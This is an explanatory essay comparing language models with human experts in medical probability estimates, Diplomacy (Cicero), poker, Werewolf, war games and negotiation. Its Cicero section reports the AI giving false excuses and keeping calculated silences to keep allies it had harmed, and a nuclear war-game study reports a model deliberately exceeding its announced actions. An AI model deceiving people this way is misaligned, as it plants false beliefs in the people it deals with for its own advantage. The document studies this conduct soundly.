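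Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease and all of them test positive. Of the 99,900 without it, 5%, or 4,995, also test positive. The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is therefore 100 / (100 + 4,995), or about 2%. The practitioners' median answer was 95%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

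For a positive result, the likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 1 / 0.05 = 20. The odds rise from 1/999 to 20/999, which is again about 2%.

In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the same question and four realistic cases from the survey, 100 times each. The table shows median estimates before a test and after a positive result.

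| Case | Range from published evidence | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 25–42%, then 46–65% | 80%, then 95% | 72%, then 95% |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 0.2–0.3%, then 3–9% | 5%, then 50% | 1%, then 8% |
| Heart disease, exercise stress test | 1–4%, then 2–11% | 10%, then 70% | 3%, then 69% |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 0–1%, then 0–8% | 20%, then 80% | 26%, then 90% |
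| Invented disease | After the test: 2% | 95% | 2% |

GPT-4 solved the abstract problem but did not reliably apply the same reasoning to a patient. In the heart case, it started from a realistic risk of 3%. A positive stress test has a likelihood ratio of 2.0 to 2.7, so the risk should have risen to between 6% and 8%. GPT-4 raised it to 69%, which implies a ratio of about 72. Morgan and colleagues estimated the clinicians' typical ratio at 21, so GPT-4 overestimated the effect of the result even more than the clinicians did, though its final figure was almost the same as theirs. It may have learned from medical writing how alarmed clinicians are by a positive stress test.

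The urinary case described a man whose only urinary symptom was foul-smelling urine, but the question labeled it a possible infection. That label misled GPT-4, though some clinicians discounted it.

After negative results, GPT-4's average error was smaller than the clinicians' in every case. Rodman and colleagues think this was mainly because its answers varied less. Goldberg's formulas had the same advantage over the psychologists they were modeled on. Brodeur and colleagues later gave the cases to o1-preview, a model trained to reason. It did about as well as GPT-4, except that its estimates for the stress test were closer to the evidence.

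### When a prediction causes the outcome

In prognosis, even real outcomes can mislead, because the prediction can change them. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* presents the hypothetical case of Hans, a 62-year-old man in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His physicians expect severe brain damage, his family agrees to end life support, and he dies. The decision may be reasonable, but nobody can find out whether the prognosis was right.

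Such decisions account for many of the recorded deaths. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* found that almost all patients like Hans who died of their brain injury died after doctors had withdrawn care. Doctors also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was uncertain. *Burying our mistakes* cites evidence that physicians tend to be too pessimistic about brain injuries.

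Suppose 100 coma patients receive a hopeless prognosis, but ten of them would recover with continued treatment. Doctors withdraw treatment from 80 patients, including eight of those ten. The records will then show two recoveries, so the prognosis will seem to have been right 98% of the time instead of 90%. A model trained on the records would learn the higher figure, and it would look well calibrated at any hospital that withdraws treatment equally often.

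The size of this effect is uncertain. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which 14.5% of brain-injured patients who arrived with the lowest possible coma score had a good outcome six months later. The review also notes that a professional society advises waiting at least 72 hours before withdrawing treatment. But *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports no unexpected late recoveries among patients whom doctors kept alive despite a poor prognosis, at a hospital that usually waited at least seven days. This is reassuring about careful prognosis at that hospital, but it is little evidence about hasty decisions elsewhere.

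If NYUTron flags a patient and a nurse's phone call prevents the readmission, the warning will look like a false alarm. NYUTron's 2022 trial avoided this problem because nobody acted on the predictions. Once hospitals act on them, they will need to record what staff did in response, or later models will learn from outcomes that earlier predictions influenced.

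## How much of Cicero's success in Diplomacy came from imitation, and how much from planning?

Cicero, an AI system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, did better than most of the people it played against in an online league in 2022. Planning supplied most of its strength on the board. Imitating human players let it talk to them in English and predict what they would do. Researchers have found little evidence that its messages helped it win.

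Nobody can say what percentage of Cicero's success came from planning, because the planner relied on imitation at every step. But researchers have built simpler Diplomacy programs that lack one part or another, and their results give a good idea of how much each part contributed.

### How the game works

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 regions called supply centres. Before each round of moves, the players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. An attack usually fails when both sides have equal support, so a player needs a neighbour's help to make much progress. Players bargain for that help with promises the rules don't oblige them to keep.

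A player who captures 18 centres wins outright. Otherwise, in the games Cicero played, each player's share of the points was proportional to the square of their number of centres. If four survivors hold 10, 10, 8 and 6 centres, the squares add up to 300, so each leader gets 100/300, or 33%. Seven equally good players would average about 14.3% each.

### From a plan to a message

The system's language model had 2.7 billion parameters and had first learned from web text. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), trained it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. Up to that point it was a pure imitator. They expected such a model to reproduce the players' messages without improving on them, so they connected it to a planner. During a game, Cicero produced each message in four steps:

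1. **Prediction.** Models trained on human games estimated what each player was likely to do, given the board and the conversation so far.
2. **Planning.** A search program combined those predictions with estimates of how good each move was, and chose Cicero's orders for the turn.
3. **Writing.** The language model received those orders, along with the orders that would suit Cicero best among those the other player might plausibly give. It then wrote a message to fit them.
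4. **Filtering.** Other programs discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave too much away.

For example, a plan to enter Bulgaria with a neighbour's help might lead Cicero to write "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Cicero made a new plan whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the move from its latest plan.

To learn the third step, the language model needed examples of messages paired with the plans behind them, but human players don't record their plans, and they sometimes lie. According to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), the team used a model to estimate how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the next turn, and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. The team then trained a second model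 on the remaining turns to infer the orders that a conversation implied. They used it to label every message with those orders, and trained the language model to write each message from its label.

The labels also included the sender's rating. During play, the program always set this rating to the top fifth of players to get messages typical of that group, much as someone might prompt a chess model for a game that White wins.

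Two expert players rated unfiltered messages for 126 situations. They didn't know which version had written each message, but they were on the team and had picked the situations themselves.

| What the language model was given | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
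| Conversation, board and planned orders | 87% | 93% | 37% |

All three versions learned by imitation, so the improvement came from the information they received. Even the best version contradicted the board in 13% of its messages. Cicero sent about 130 messages a game, so at that rate it would have made about 17 such mistakes per game. Cicero therefore needed its filters. In the league games, a set of 16 programs designed to detect nonsense rejected 53% of the messages the language model wrote.

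### The piKL formula

A planner has to predict what six other people will do. It will misjudge them if it assumes they play perfectly, but if it only copies past games, it can pick up accidental links between what people said and what they did. To address this, Meta used piKL, an algorithm introduced in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021). piKL assumes that each player tries to score well while staying close to ordinary human play.

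Let τ(a) be the probability that a human player would choose move a, according to the imitation model, and let Q(a) be the score that move can be expected to bring. piKL looks for the probabilities π(a) that maximize

Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·Σ π(a)·ln(π(a)/τ(a))

The first sum is the expected score. The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when π matches human play and grows as the two move apart. The number λ sets how much that difference costs. The solution is

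π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here is an invented example with three moves and two values of λ:

| Move | Human probability τ | Expected score Q | π when λ = 0.1 | π when λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the border | 60% | 0.20 | 53% | 3% |
| Attack a neighbour | 30% | 0.22 | 32% | 13% |
| Send the fleet north | 10% | 0.25 | 15% | 84% |

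People hold the border six times as often as they send the fleet north, but sending the fleet is worth 0.05 more. When λ is 0.1, that advantage multiplies the odds of sending the fleet by exp(0.05/0.1), or about 1.6, so holding the border is still more likely. When λ is 0.01, it multiplies the odds by exp(0.05/0.01), or about 148, and sending the fleet becomes much more likely. A move that people never make still has a probability of zero, however good it is.

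The value of a move also depends on what the other players do, so piKL repeats the calculation for all the players. Each time, it updates each player's values from the others' latest probabilities, and it averages the results.

Cicero used a smaller λ for choosing its own moves than for predicting other players' moves. It chose the move that maximized Q(a) + λ·ln τ(a), with λ = 0.003. On the scale in the table, a move ten times rarer among people needed to be worth only about 0.007 more (0.003 × ln 10) for Cicero to prefer it. So Cicero predicted that other players would behave largely like people, but its own choices depended mostly on value.

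This method also made Cicero hard to fool, even without a separate lie detector, because its predictions took account of both what a player had said and whether that player would gain by doing something else. In one example, Cicero, playing France, proposed a truce to England. When England agreed, Cicero put the chance of an English retreat at 85% and withdrew its own fleet. When England instead demanded that Cicero also give up two regions, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies in place, because leaving the regions would have made it too vulnerable.

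The values came from self-play, in which the program played against itself and learned from the results. This was outcome training, with far more outcomes than a forecasting model can get from world events. But the practice games included no conversation, because simulating it would have taken too much computation, so Cicero learned from experience which positions lead to good scores but not which messages persuade people. It learned to write messages by imitation, and the plan and the filters guided what it said.

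### How it did against people

From August to October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Meta had not told them that one of their opponents was a program. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues correctly describe Cicero's score as more than double its opponents', but this comparison makes the result sound more impressive than it is. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so Cicero's higher score necessarily lowered the average of the other six players. Cicero scored about 1.8 times an equal share, which would be 14.3%.

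Cicero ranked in the top 10% of league participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. Cicero was strong by the league's standards, but the league was not a contest among the world's best players.

The format may have helped Cicero, because players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn and a program can write to six people at once. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure also helped hide Cicero's mistakes, and they suggest that longer negotiations would be a harder test.

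### Programs that lacked one of the parts

Some of the best evidence about the separate contributions of imitation and planning comes from "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players submit orders but can't talk. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested Diplodocus, a program that combined self-play with piKL. The paper compared it with other programs, first in games among programs and then in a tournament with 62 people, where each game had one program and six people.

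| How the program learned or chose its moves | Program | Average score among programs | Average score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | SL | 6% | Not tested |
| Imitation, then a search one turn ahead | HedgeBot | 14% | Not tested |
| Self-play from scratch | DORA | 13% | 13% |
| Self-play that started from imitation | DNVI | 15% | Not tested |
| Training to beat imitations of people | BRBot | 18% | 23% |
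| Self-play that stayed close to human play | Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% |

SL, the program that only imitated people, scored less than half an equal share. It was an older model than the others, which may explain some of the gap, but Jacob and colleagues had made a cleaner comparison the year before. In a pool of eight programs, their imitation model scored 7.9% without search and 32.9% when piKL used the same model to search one turn ahead. The search evaluated positions with a model trained on human games, so the gain didn't require self-play.

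Jacob and colleagues noticed a similar weakness in chess. As in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, programs that imitated weak players seemed to surpass them, but one that imitated players rated 1900 to 1999 was hundreds of rating points weaker than those players. This is probably because stronger players plan further ahead, and a model that copies only their moves does not copy the planning.

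DORA, which trained without human data, had the opposite weakness. It had learned to play a two-player version of Diplomacy better than any person, but in the seven-player tournament it came 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games. The best strategy against a single opponent doesn't depend on the conventions of a particular group, but in a seven-player game players have to recognise offers of alliance, and DORA had learned from copies of itself to expect signals that people don't use. Starting from human play was not enough to prevent this problem, because DNVI started that way and still drifted away from human habits during training.

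Throughout training, Diplodocus was kept close to the model of human play. Its two versions came first and third in the tournament, with average scores of 27% and 26%. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. They also picked a version of it as the partner they would most like to have.

These scores have standard errors of about four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus was better than the best human player, who averaged 25% over 13 games and came second. It doesn't clearly show that Diplodocus was better than BRBot either. The contractor that ran the tournament also ended some of the first 80 or so games too early. But Diplodocus led by a wide margin in the much larger set of games among programs.

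Planning also produced strategies that experienced players avoid. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero. He recalls that Diplodocus built a fleet when playing Germany, which people usually treat as a land power. This left Germany's western border weak, but most French players didn't attack because a German fleet seemed no threat to them. In one game as England, Diplodocus abandoned its entire homeland, later recaptured territory there and finished in a strong position. Zijlstra says he now copies some of its ideas but still finds its full German opening too risky. A program that only imitated players like him probably would not have found that opening.

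### Did Cicero's messages help it win?

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games between Cicero and people recruited from Diplomacy forums. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. Unlike in Meta's league games, the people knew some of their opponents were programs.

Cicero won 20 of the games, but copies of it held 99 of the 168 places, so about 14 wins would be expected even if it played no better than the people. The supply centre counts are more convincing, because Cicero finished with more centres than people did with every power, though its lead ranged from 0.2 centres as Italy to 6.9 as Austria.

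To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of talks. For example, if Germany planned to enter the North Sea but went to Sweden after England suggested it, they counted England's suggestion as a success. A program extracted the suggestions from the messages.

| Sender and receiver | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a commitment the sender broke |
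|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people, even though both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. Cicero's suggestions may have been less convincing, but people may also have resisted them because they suspected that a program had sent them. People admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero (273 messages) and about 2% of their messages to each other (45 messages).

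It is less certain how well people could recognise Cicero. By the end of a game, their guesses had an average F-score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. But most of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero, so if the score measures how well people identified the copies, someone who guessed that every opponent was a copy would also have scored about 0.8.

The figures for broken commitments are less reliable than those for persuasion. When Wongkamjan and colleagues checked a sample, only about half of the broken commitments their program had flagged were real. The program also covered only specific moves, so it missed cases such as a player agreeing to an alliance without meaning it.

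Researchers also tested whether Cicero needed to talk, using 180 games among seven copies of it. Three copies could send messages and four could not. The three sent their normal messages in some games, only messages about moves in others, and random messages from old games in the rest. Compared with random messages, the better of the other two conditions added 0.2 supply centres, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia made a larger difference, adding 2.8 centres.

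This is good evidence that Cicero's messages helped it little in games against copies of itself, but weaker evidence about games with people. Cicero's decisions depended heavily on the state of the board, whereas a person may well attack a neighbour who sends nonsense or nothing at all. Cicero may have needed sensible conversation to pass as an ordinary player and find allies, even if conversation was not the reason it did better than ordinary players.

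### Did Cicero deceive people?

Meta's team wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They had removed many apparent lies from the training data, and the language model based its messages on the orders Cicero planned to give. Zijlstra adds that honesty also has a strategic benefit, because each lie in Diplomacy makes the other player less likely to trust the next message.

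In *AI deception*, a 2024 survey, Peter Park and colleagues disputed Meta's description of Cicero. They argued that it had planned deceptions, broken agreements and told outright falsehoods. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea. It then told England that it would help if anyone attacked there, and told Germany that England suspected nothing.

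Both sides can point to features of Cicero's design. The plan controlled what Cicero said about its orders for the turn, but it had much less control over general assurances, and a promise to help if something happened was not an order. Cicero also changed its plan whenever a better one appeared and did not have to tell the people it had already spoken to, so a promise could match the plan when Cicero made it and become false later.

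The filters also led to misleading silences. According to Zijlstra, when Cicero had decided to attack someone, the language model wrote honest messages about the attack. The filter rejected all of them because sending them would have hurt Cicero's position, so the victim heard nothing. On the next turn, Cicero would often apologise and claim that it hadn't seen the other player's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it had picked this up from human players, who often say it after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well, unless Cicero used it on the same person more than once.

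The excuse was false, and it helped Cicero keep an ally it had just harmed. But nothing in Zijlstra's account suggests that the planner chose the excuse for that purpose. The planner chose only moves, and the language model produced the excuse because people in that situation write such things. Here Cicero seems to have learned both a social skill and a form of dishonesty through imitation.

Meta's claim about Cicero's honesty is reasonable if honesty means that statements about the next move match the current plan, and the lower rate of broken commitments that Wongkamjan and colleagues found supports it, but the claim is too generous if honesty also rules out false excuses and calculated silence. Park and colleagues are right that Cicero left people with false beliefs that benefited it. Their claim that this was premeditated is harder to support, because Cicero planned its moves one turn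 at a time and, according to Bakhtin and colleagues, did not model how its messages would affect a relationship over the whole game.

Even a program that can't talk can look treacherous. Zijlstra describes a silent game in which Diplodocus, as Italy, entered his territory and then repeatedly gave his units tactically useless support. When he took this as an offer of friendship and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus attacked at once. The support may have been a trap, or Diplodocus may have cooperated until attacking became the better move.

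### General-purpose language models at the board

Meta built Cicero to play only Diplomacy, using a language model that is tiny by current standards. Later researchers have tried general-purpose language models instead, with much less engineering specific to the game.

*DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned to choose moves in no-press Diplomacy, where players cannot talk to each other. In each test game, it controlled one power and six copies of another program controlled the rest. The opposing programs included Cicero, with and without its search. The developers reported that their model outperformed Cicero, but this result concerns only tactics.

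*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) returns to the version of the game with negotiation. Its scaffold describes the board in text, so that any language model can negotiate and give orders without special training. In its main comparison, each model played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small open model. Every model therefore started from the same position, but a favourable one, since France was the easiest power to play in the experiments by Wongkamjan and colleagues.

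A general-purpose model has no separate planner that assigns a value to every position, so any planning happens in its written reasoning, which reinforcement learning has also shaped. This makes it harder than it was with Cicero to tell how much of a good result came from imitation and how much from planning.

These comparisons were between programs, so they don't establish how well a general-purpose model would do against strong human players. For games with negotiation, the main evidence about play with people still comes from Cicero's 40 league games and the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran. Results between programs may not predict results with people. DORA, for example, played very well with copies of itself but finished in the bottom third of a tournament with people.

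## How do language models compare with people in other strategic games and war games?

Language models play poker far better than they did in 2023, but researchers have tested them mainly against programs and each other, so it is unclear how they would do against professionals. In Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, prompted models seem to do worse than people, while systems trained for the game do about as well. War games have no right answers, so comparing models with experts can show how their choices differ but not whose are better.

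The amount of feedback differs between these games. A poker player knows how much she won on each hand, but luck makes it hard to tell how well she played. Werewolf players find out which side won but rarely which remark exposed them. A war game about a crisis that never happened has no real outcome to learn from.

### Poker against programs

Most of the poker research uses Texas hold'em. In the two-player, no-limit version, each player holds two private cards, shares up to five more on the table, and can bet any amount. Unlike political analysts, serious poker players can check their decisions with a solver, a program that calculates a strategy close to a Nash equilibrium. Someone who plays an exact equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

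*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested more than a dozen language models over 5,000 hands of poker each against GTO Wizard AI, a program that learned by playing against itself and approximates an equilibrium. The models received a text description of each hand and had no tools. The researchers, who work for the company that makes the program, corrected statistically for luck, which made each hand about as informative as ten uncorrected hands.

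Results are in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. GPT-5.3's result had a margin of error of about 3 big blinds per 100 hands. Without the correction, the margin of error would have been about 9, more than the 5 per 100 hands that a strong professional typically wins.

| Player | Big blinds lost per 100 hands against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 136.2 |
| A program that always folds when it can't check | 64.6 |
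| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 |
| Slumbot, champion poker program of 2018 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | 16.0 |

At poker, GPT-4 would have done better by folding, while GPT-5.3 did about as well as Slumbot. The models probably learned poker strategy from books and forums, and reasoning, which developers strengthen with reinforcement learning, seems to have helped them use it. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning lost 107.9 big blinds per 100 hands, while GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting lost 17.8, though the two also differ in size.

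These figures do not measure how far the models are from professionals. Professionals earn their usual winnings against other people, and they would probably lose to GTO Wizard AI too.

The test may also overstate the models' skill, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses to one who notices the pattern. The models had similarly predictable habits. For example, before the shared cards appeared, GPT-5.3 re-raised only when it held one of the very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold whenever it did.

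Other tournaments pit models against each other. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 won a five-day contest among nine models. The models struggled with bluffing and basic arithmetic. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, GPT-5.2 had the highest rating of 17 models after 20,000 hands. These rankings show which model is strongest but include no human score for comparison.

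### Good explanations and bad decisions

Models can explain poker strategy much better than they apply it. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several older models' written reasoning with their moves. One small model correctly reasoned that its ten and three were weak and that it should fold, but then it raised.

The researchers call this a "knowing–doing gap", but their scores suggest that factual errors were often the bigger problem. They used GPT-4.1-mini to rate the models' reasoning from 0 to 2. In Leduc hold'em, a simplified game with six cards, the same small model scored 1.53 for acting on its own reasoning but only 0.18 for getting the facts right. Even GPT-4o, a much stronger model, once called a king and ten weak when that hand had about a 60% chance of winning.

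Dai and colleagues then tried to improve a 7-billion-parameter model. They first trained it to imitate about 5,000 examples that combined a solver's moves with expert-style explanations. One version then practised by self-play and learned only from its results. Another received a solver's feedback on every move. The last column of the table gives the average chips won or lost over 100 hands of Leduc hold'em against each of the seven opponents that all three versions faced.

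| Version | Use of strategic principles (0–2) | Factual accuracy (0–2) | Average chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.95 | 0.86 | −47.9 |
| Imitation, then results of self-play | 1.89 | 0.88 | −80.5 |
| Imitation, then solver feedback on each move | 1.93 | 1.06 | −15.3 |

The version in the second row learned to sound like an expert, as its reasoning score shows, but there is no sign that it played any better. Luck may explain some of its extra losses, because 100 hands is a short match. The same training did help in Kuhn poker, an even simpler game with three cards. This suggests that learning from wins and losses is harder in larger games, because it is hard to tell from a single result which decision was wrong.

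The model played best when it could call a solver during the game. It then lost only 3 chips in 100 hands to a program that closely approximates an equilibrium. But the solver chose the moves, as the planner did in Cicero.

In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) explain the models' mistakes differently. They argue that a model often knows the relevant principles but applies the wrong one to the hand it is playing. Their scaffold classifies the cards and the betting so far, retrieves advice that expert players have written for that situation, and narrows the choice to a few reasonable moves. The language model then picks one.

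Against GTO Wizard AI, the scaffold reduced GPT-5.5's losses from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 20.4 to 8.0. Neither model needed further training, which fits the idea that they had knowledge they weren't using. But the scaffold also gives the model tables of how often to play each opening hand, so it supplies some answers as well as reminders. It also helps with the more basic problem of misreading hands. Li and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 misread three fours as a king and queen with no pair.

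### Werewolf

In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the werewolf team, and the others, the villagers, try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, announced that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf ranking on Game Arena, a platform where models compete with each other. Kelly reports that the two models could spot players whose votes contradicted their public claims. This skill would also help against people, but a game played in text leaves out the hesitation and facial expressions that people rely on in person.

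Agarwal, Rana and colleagues describe language models in *WOLF* as convincing liars that are weak at detecting lies. When models play only each other, these two findings partly overlap, because a lie succeeds when the listener fails to detect it. Only games with people can show whether a model lies unusually well or its opponents are gullible.

*The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) describes a language model trained to persuade the next player in a strategic game. Its reward was the probability that the player would give the desired reply, minus the probability of an undesired one. Another language model estimated these probabilities, so the first model learned what influences a language model, without having to win a game or persuade a person.

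Wizwand's *Social Deduction Game Play on Werewolf against human players (test)*, a page of collected benchmark results, lists win rates in games with people. A model with a standard prompt won 20.7% of its games, and people won 40%. LSPO, a system trained to play Werewolf, won 41.3%, or 44.1% with the persuasive speaker added. The page doesn't give the number of games, so LSPO's small lead over people may be luck. The prompted model trailed people by a larger margin, which suggests that imitating human conversation is not enough to match human play.

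### National security experts and a crisis near Taiwan

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 experts from the military, intelligence agencies, government and universities. The experts played in 48 teams, each advising the US president during a fictional crisis in 2026. A US aircraft carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

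The game had two moves:

1. The team recommended a response and decided how the navy could use a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew was trained.
2. The president used the weapon whatever the team had advised, and it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The team then responded to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

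GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. In each game, one model wrote the discussion among all six team members and then chose the team's actions. The researchers ran 80 games for each version of the instructions. Developers had trained these models on human text and on people's preferences, but not on the outcomes of crises.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. "About as often" means the researchers found no statistically significant difference, but with only 48 human teams, they could have missed some real ones.

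The models were sometimes less aggressive than the experts. On the first move, all three were more likely than the experts to order the navy to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use the AI weapon, though only to select targets. After the misfire, all three were more likely to increase weapons production at home.

### Nuclear crises between models

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that models acting on their own tended to escalate simulated conflicts and could start arms races. The study helped start the debate, but the models it tested are now several generations old.

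In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers, against each other or copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time.

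At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in most games. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. But all-out nuclear war was rare. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when a rule simulating accidents turned a less extreme choice into a full attack.

Payne's design also makes it possible to compare words with actions. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. In poker, raising after deciding to fold is a mistake, but a mismatch in Payne's game could be a deliberate bluff because the announcement was public. Claude sometimes explained in its private reasoning why it was exceeding its announcement.

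In their predictions, the models more clearly failed to use their own observations. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real strike, but predicted only another threat on the turn when GPT-5.2 attacked.

The models often reasoned like strategists such as Thomas Schelling, who wrote about the value of seeming unpredictable, and Payne takes this as support for parts of their theories. But this is weak evidence that the theories are right about how leaders behave, because the models had probably learned from text about them and may be repeating it.

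### Why more aggressive doesn't mean worse

A more aggressive response can be safer. Suppose restraint leads to war 10% of the time if China is bluffing and 40% of the time if it is preparing to attack, while a forceful response leads to war 20% of the time in either case. Force is then safer whenever the chance that China is preparing to attack is above one third. An expert and a model could choose differently because they estimate that chance differently, and we can't tell whose estimate is better when the crisis is fictional.

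Lamparth and colleagues designed their game to have no best action, and a team's first choice did not affect what happened next. Scoring a model by its agreement with the experts would therefore treat their consensus as the answer key. The experts know much more than ordinary people about military forces and diplomacy, but they have had almost no feedback on crises between nuclear powers, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A nuclear war can't be undone, which is a good reason to accept less risk, so people may still prefer a cautious adviser. That preference doesn't show that the adviser judges the risk accurately.

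A model can also escalate because the game rewards it. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost all four it played against other models. Its opponents won by escalating, which harmed no real people. Human players might also take more risks in a game than in a real crisis, but Payne's study included no human players.

### What war games can still reveal

The amount of discussion a model writes before choosing shouldn't affect its decision, but when Lamparth and colleagues varied it, more discussion generally led to more aggressive choices. With longer discussions, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to the experts' level of aggression, while GPT-4o tended to exceed it. Whether a model seems more aggressive than experts therefore depends partly on how researchers ask the question.

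Instructions also had effects the president probably would not have wanted. Adding his three priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to hold fire, although they did not fire more often.

Deadlines had a large effect in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 won none of its games against other models without a deadline, but with one it won six of eight and escalated much further. This could still be consistent behavior, because a losing player has less reason to be patient when time is running out. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, which may have contributed. Either way, a model that seems restrained in one test may not be restrained in another.

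The models in the Taiwan game also failed to represent different kinds of people. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Lamparth and colleagues called this a "farcical harmony" and expected better models to reduce it.

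Consistency is useful when a model copies a clinician, because it removes random errors, but it is a weakness in a war game, where planners want to see how differently people might react to the same crisis. If the model always plays roughly the same person, planners who run eighty games with it will miss reactions that a few human teams would have shown them.

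## Do language models negotiate and persuade as well as skilled people?

In text conversations, language models now change people's minds more than champion debaters do and raise more money for charity than professional fundraisers. The evidence on negotiation is weaker because the main studies did not test models against professional negotiators. GPT-5 roughly matched business students who had just taken a negotiation course.

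### What a negotiator never finds out

Negotiators rarely learn the best deal they could have got. Each side has a reservation price, the worst price it would accept, and good reason to hide it. A side's surplus is the difference between the agreed price and its reservation price, and the joint gain is the sum of the two surpluses.

Suppose a woman would pay up to $10,000 for a used car and the seller would accept $8,000. Having the car this week is worth an extra $600 to her, and would cost the seller $100 in trouble. Here are three deals they might reach:

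| Deal | Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,800 | $200 | $1,800 | $2,000 |
| $9,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| $9,300, with the car this week | $1,300 | $1,200 | $2,500 |

If the buyer is friendly and open, she may mention early on that she could go up to $10,000. The seller thanks her, comes down to $9,800, and they part on good terms. She probably thinks she did well because she paid less than her limit, but she got only 10% of the joint gain. Because they didn't discuss timing, neither learns that they could have agreed on $10,000 with the car handed over this week, which would have left both better off, with a surplus of $600 for her and $1,900 for the seller.

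A rater who doesn't know the worst terms each side would accept might well give a negotiation a high rating because the conversation was pleasant, so training on human ratings could make a language model a pleasant negotiator without making it a good one.

### Programs that settled too easily

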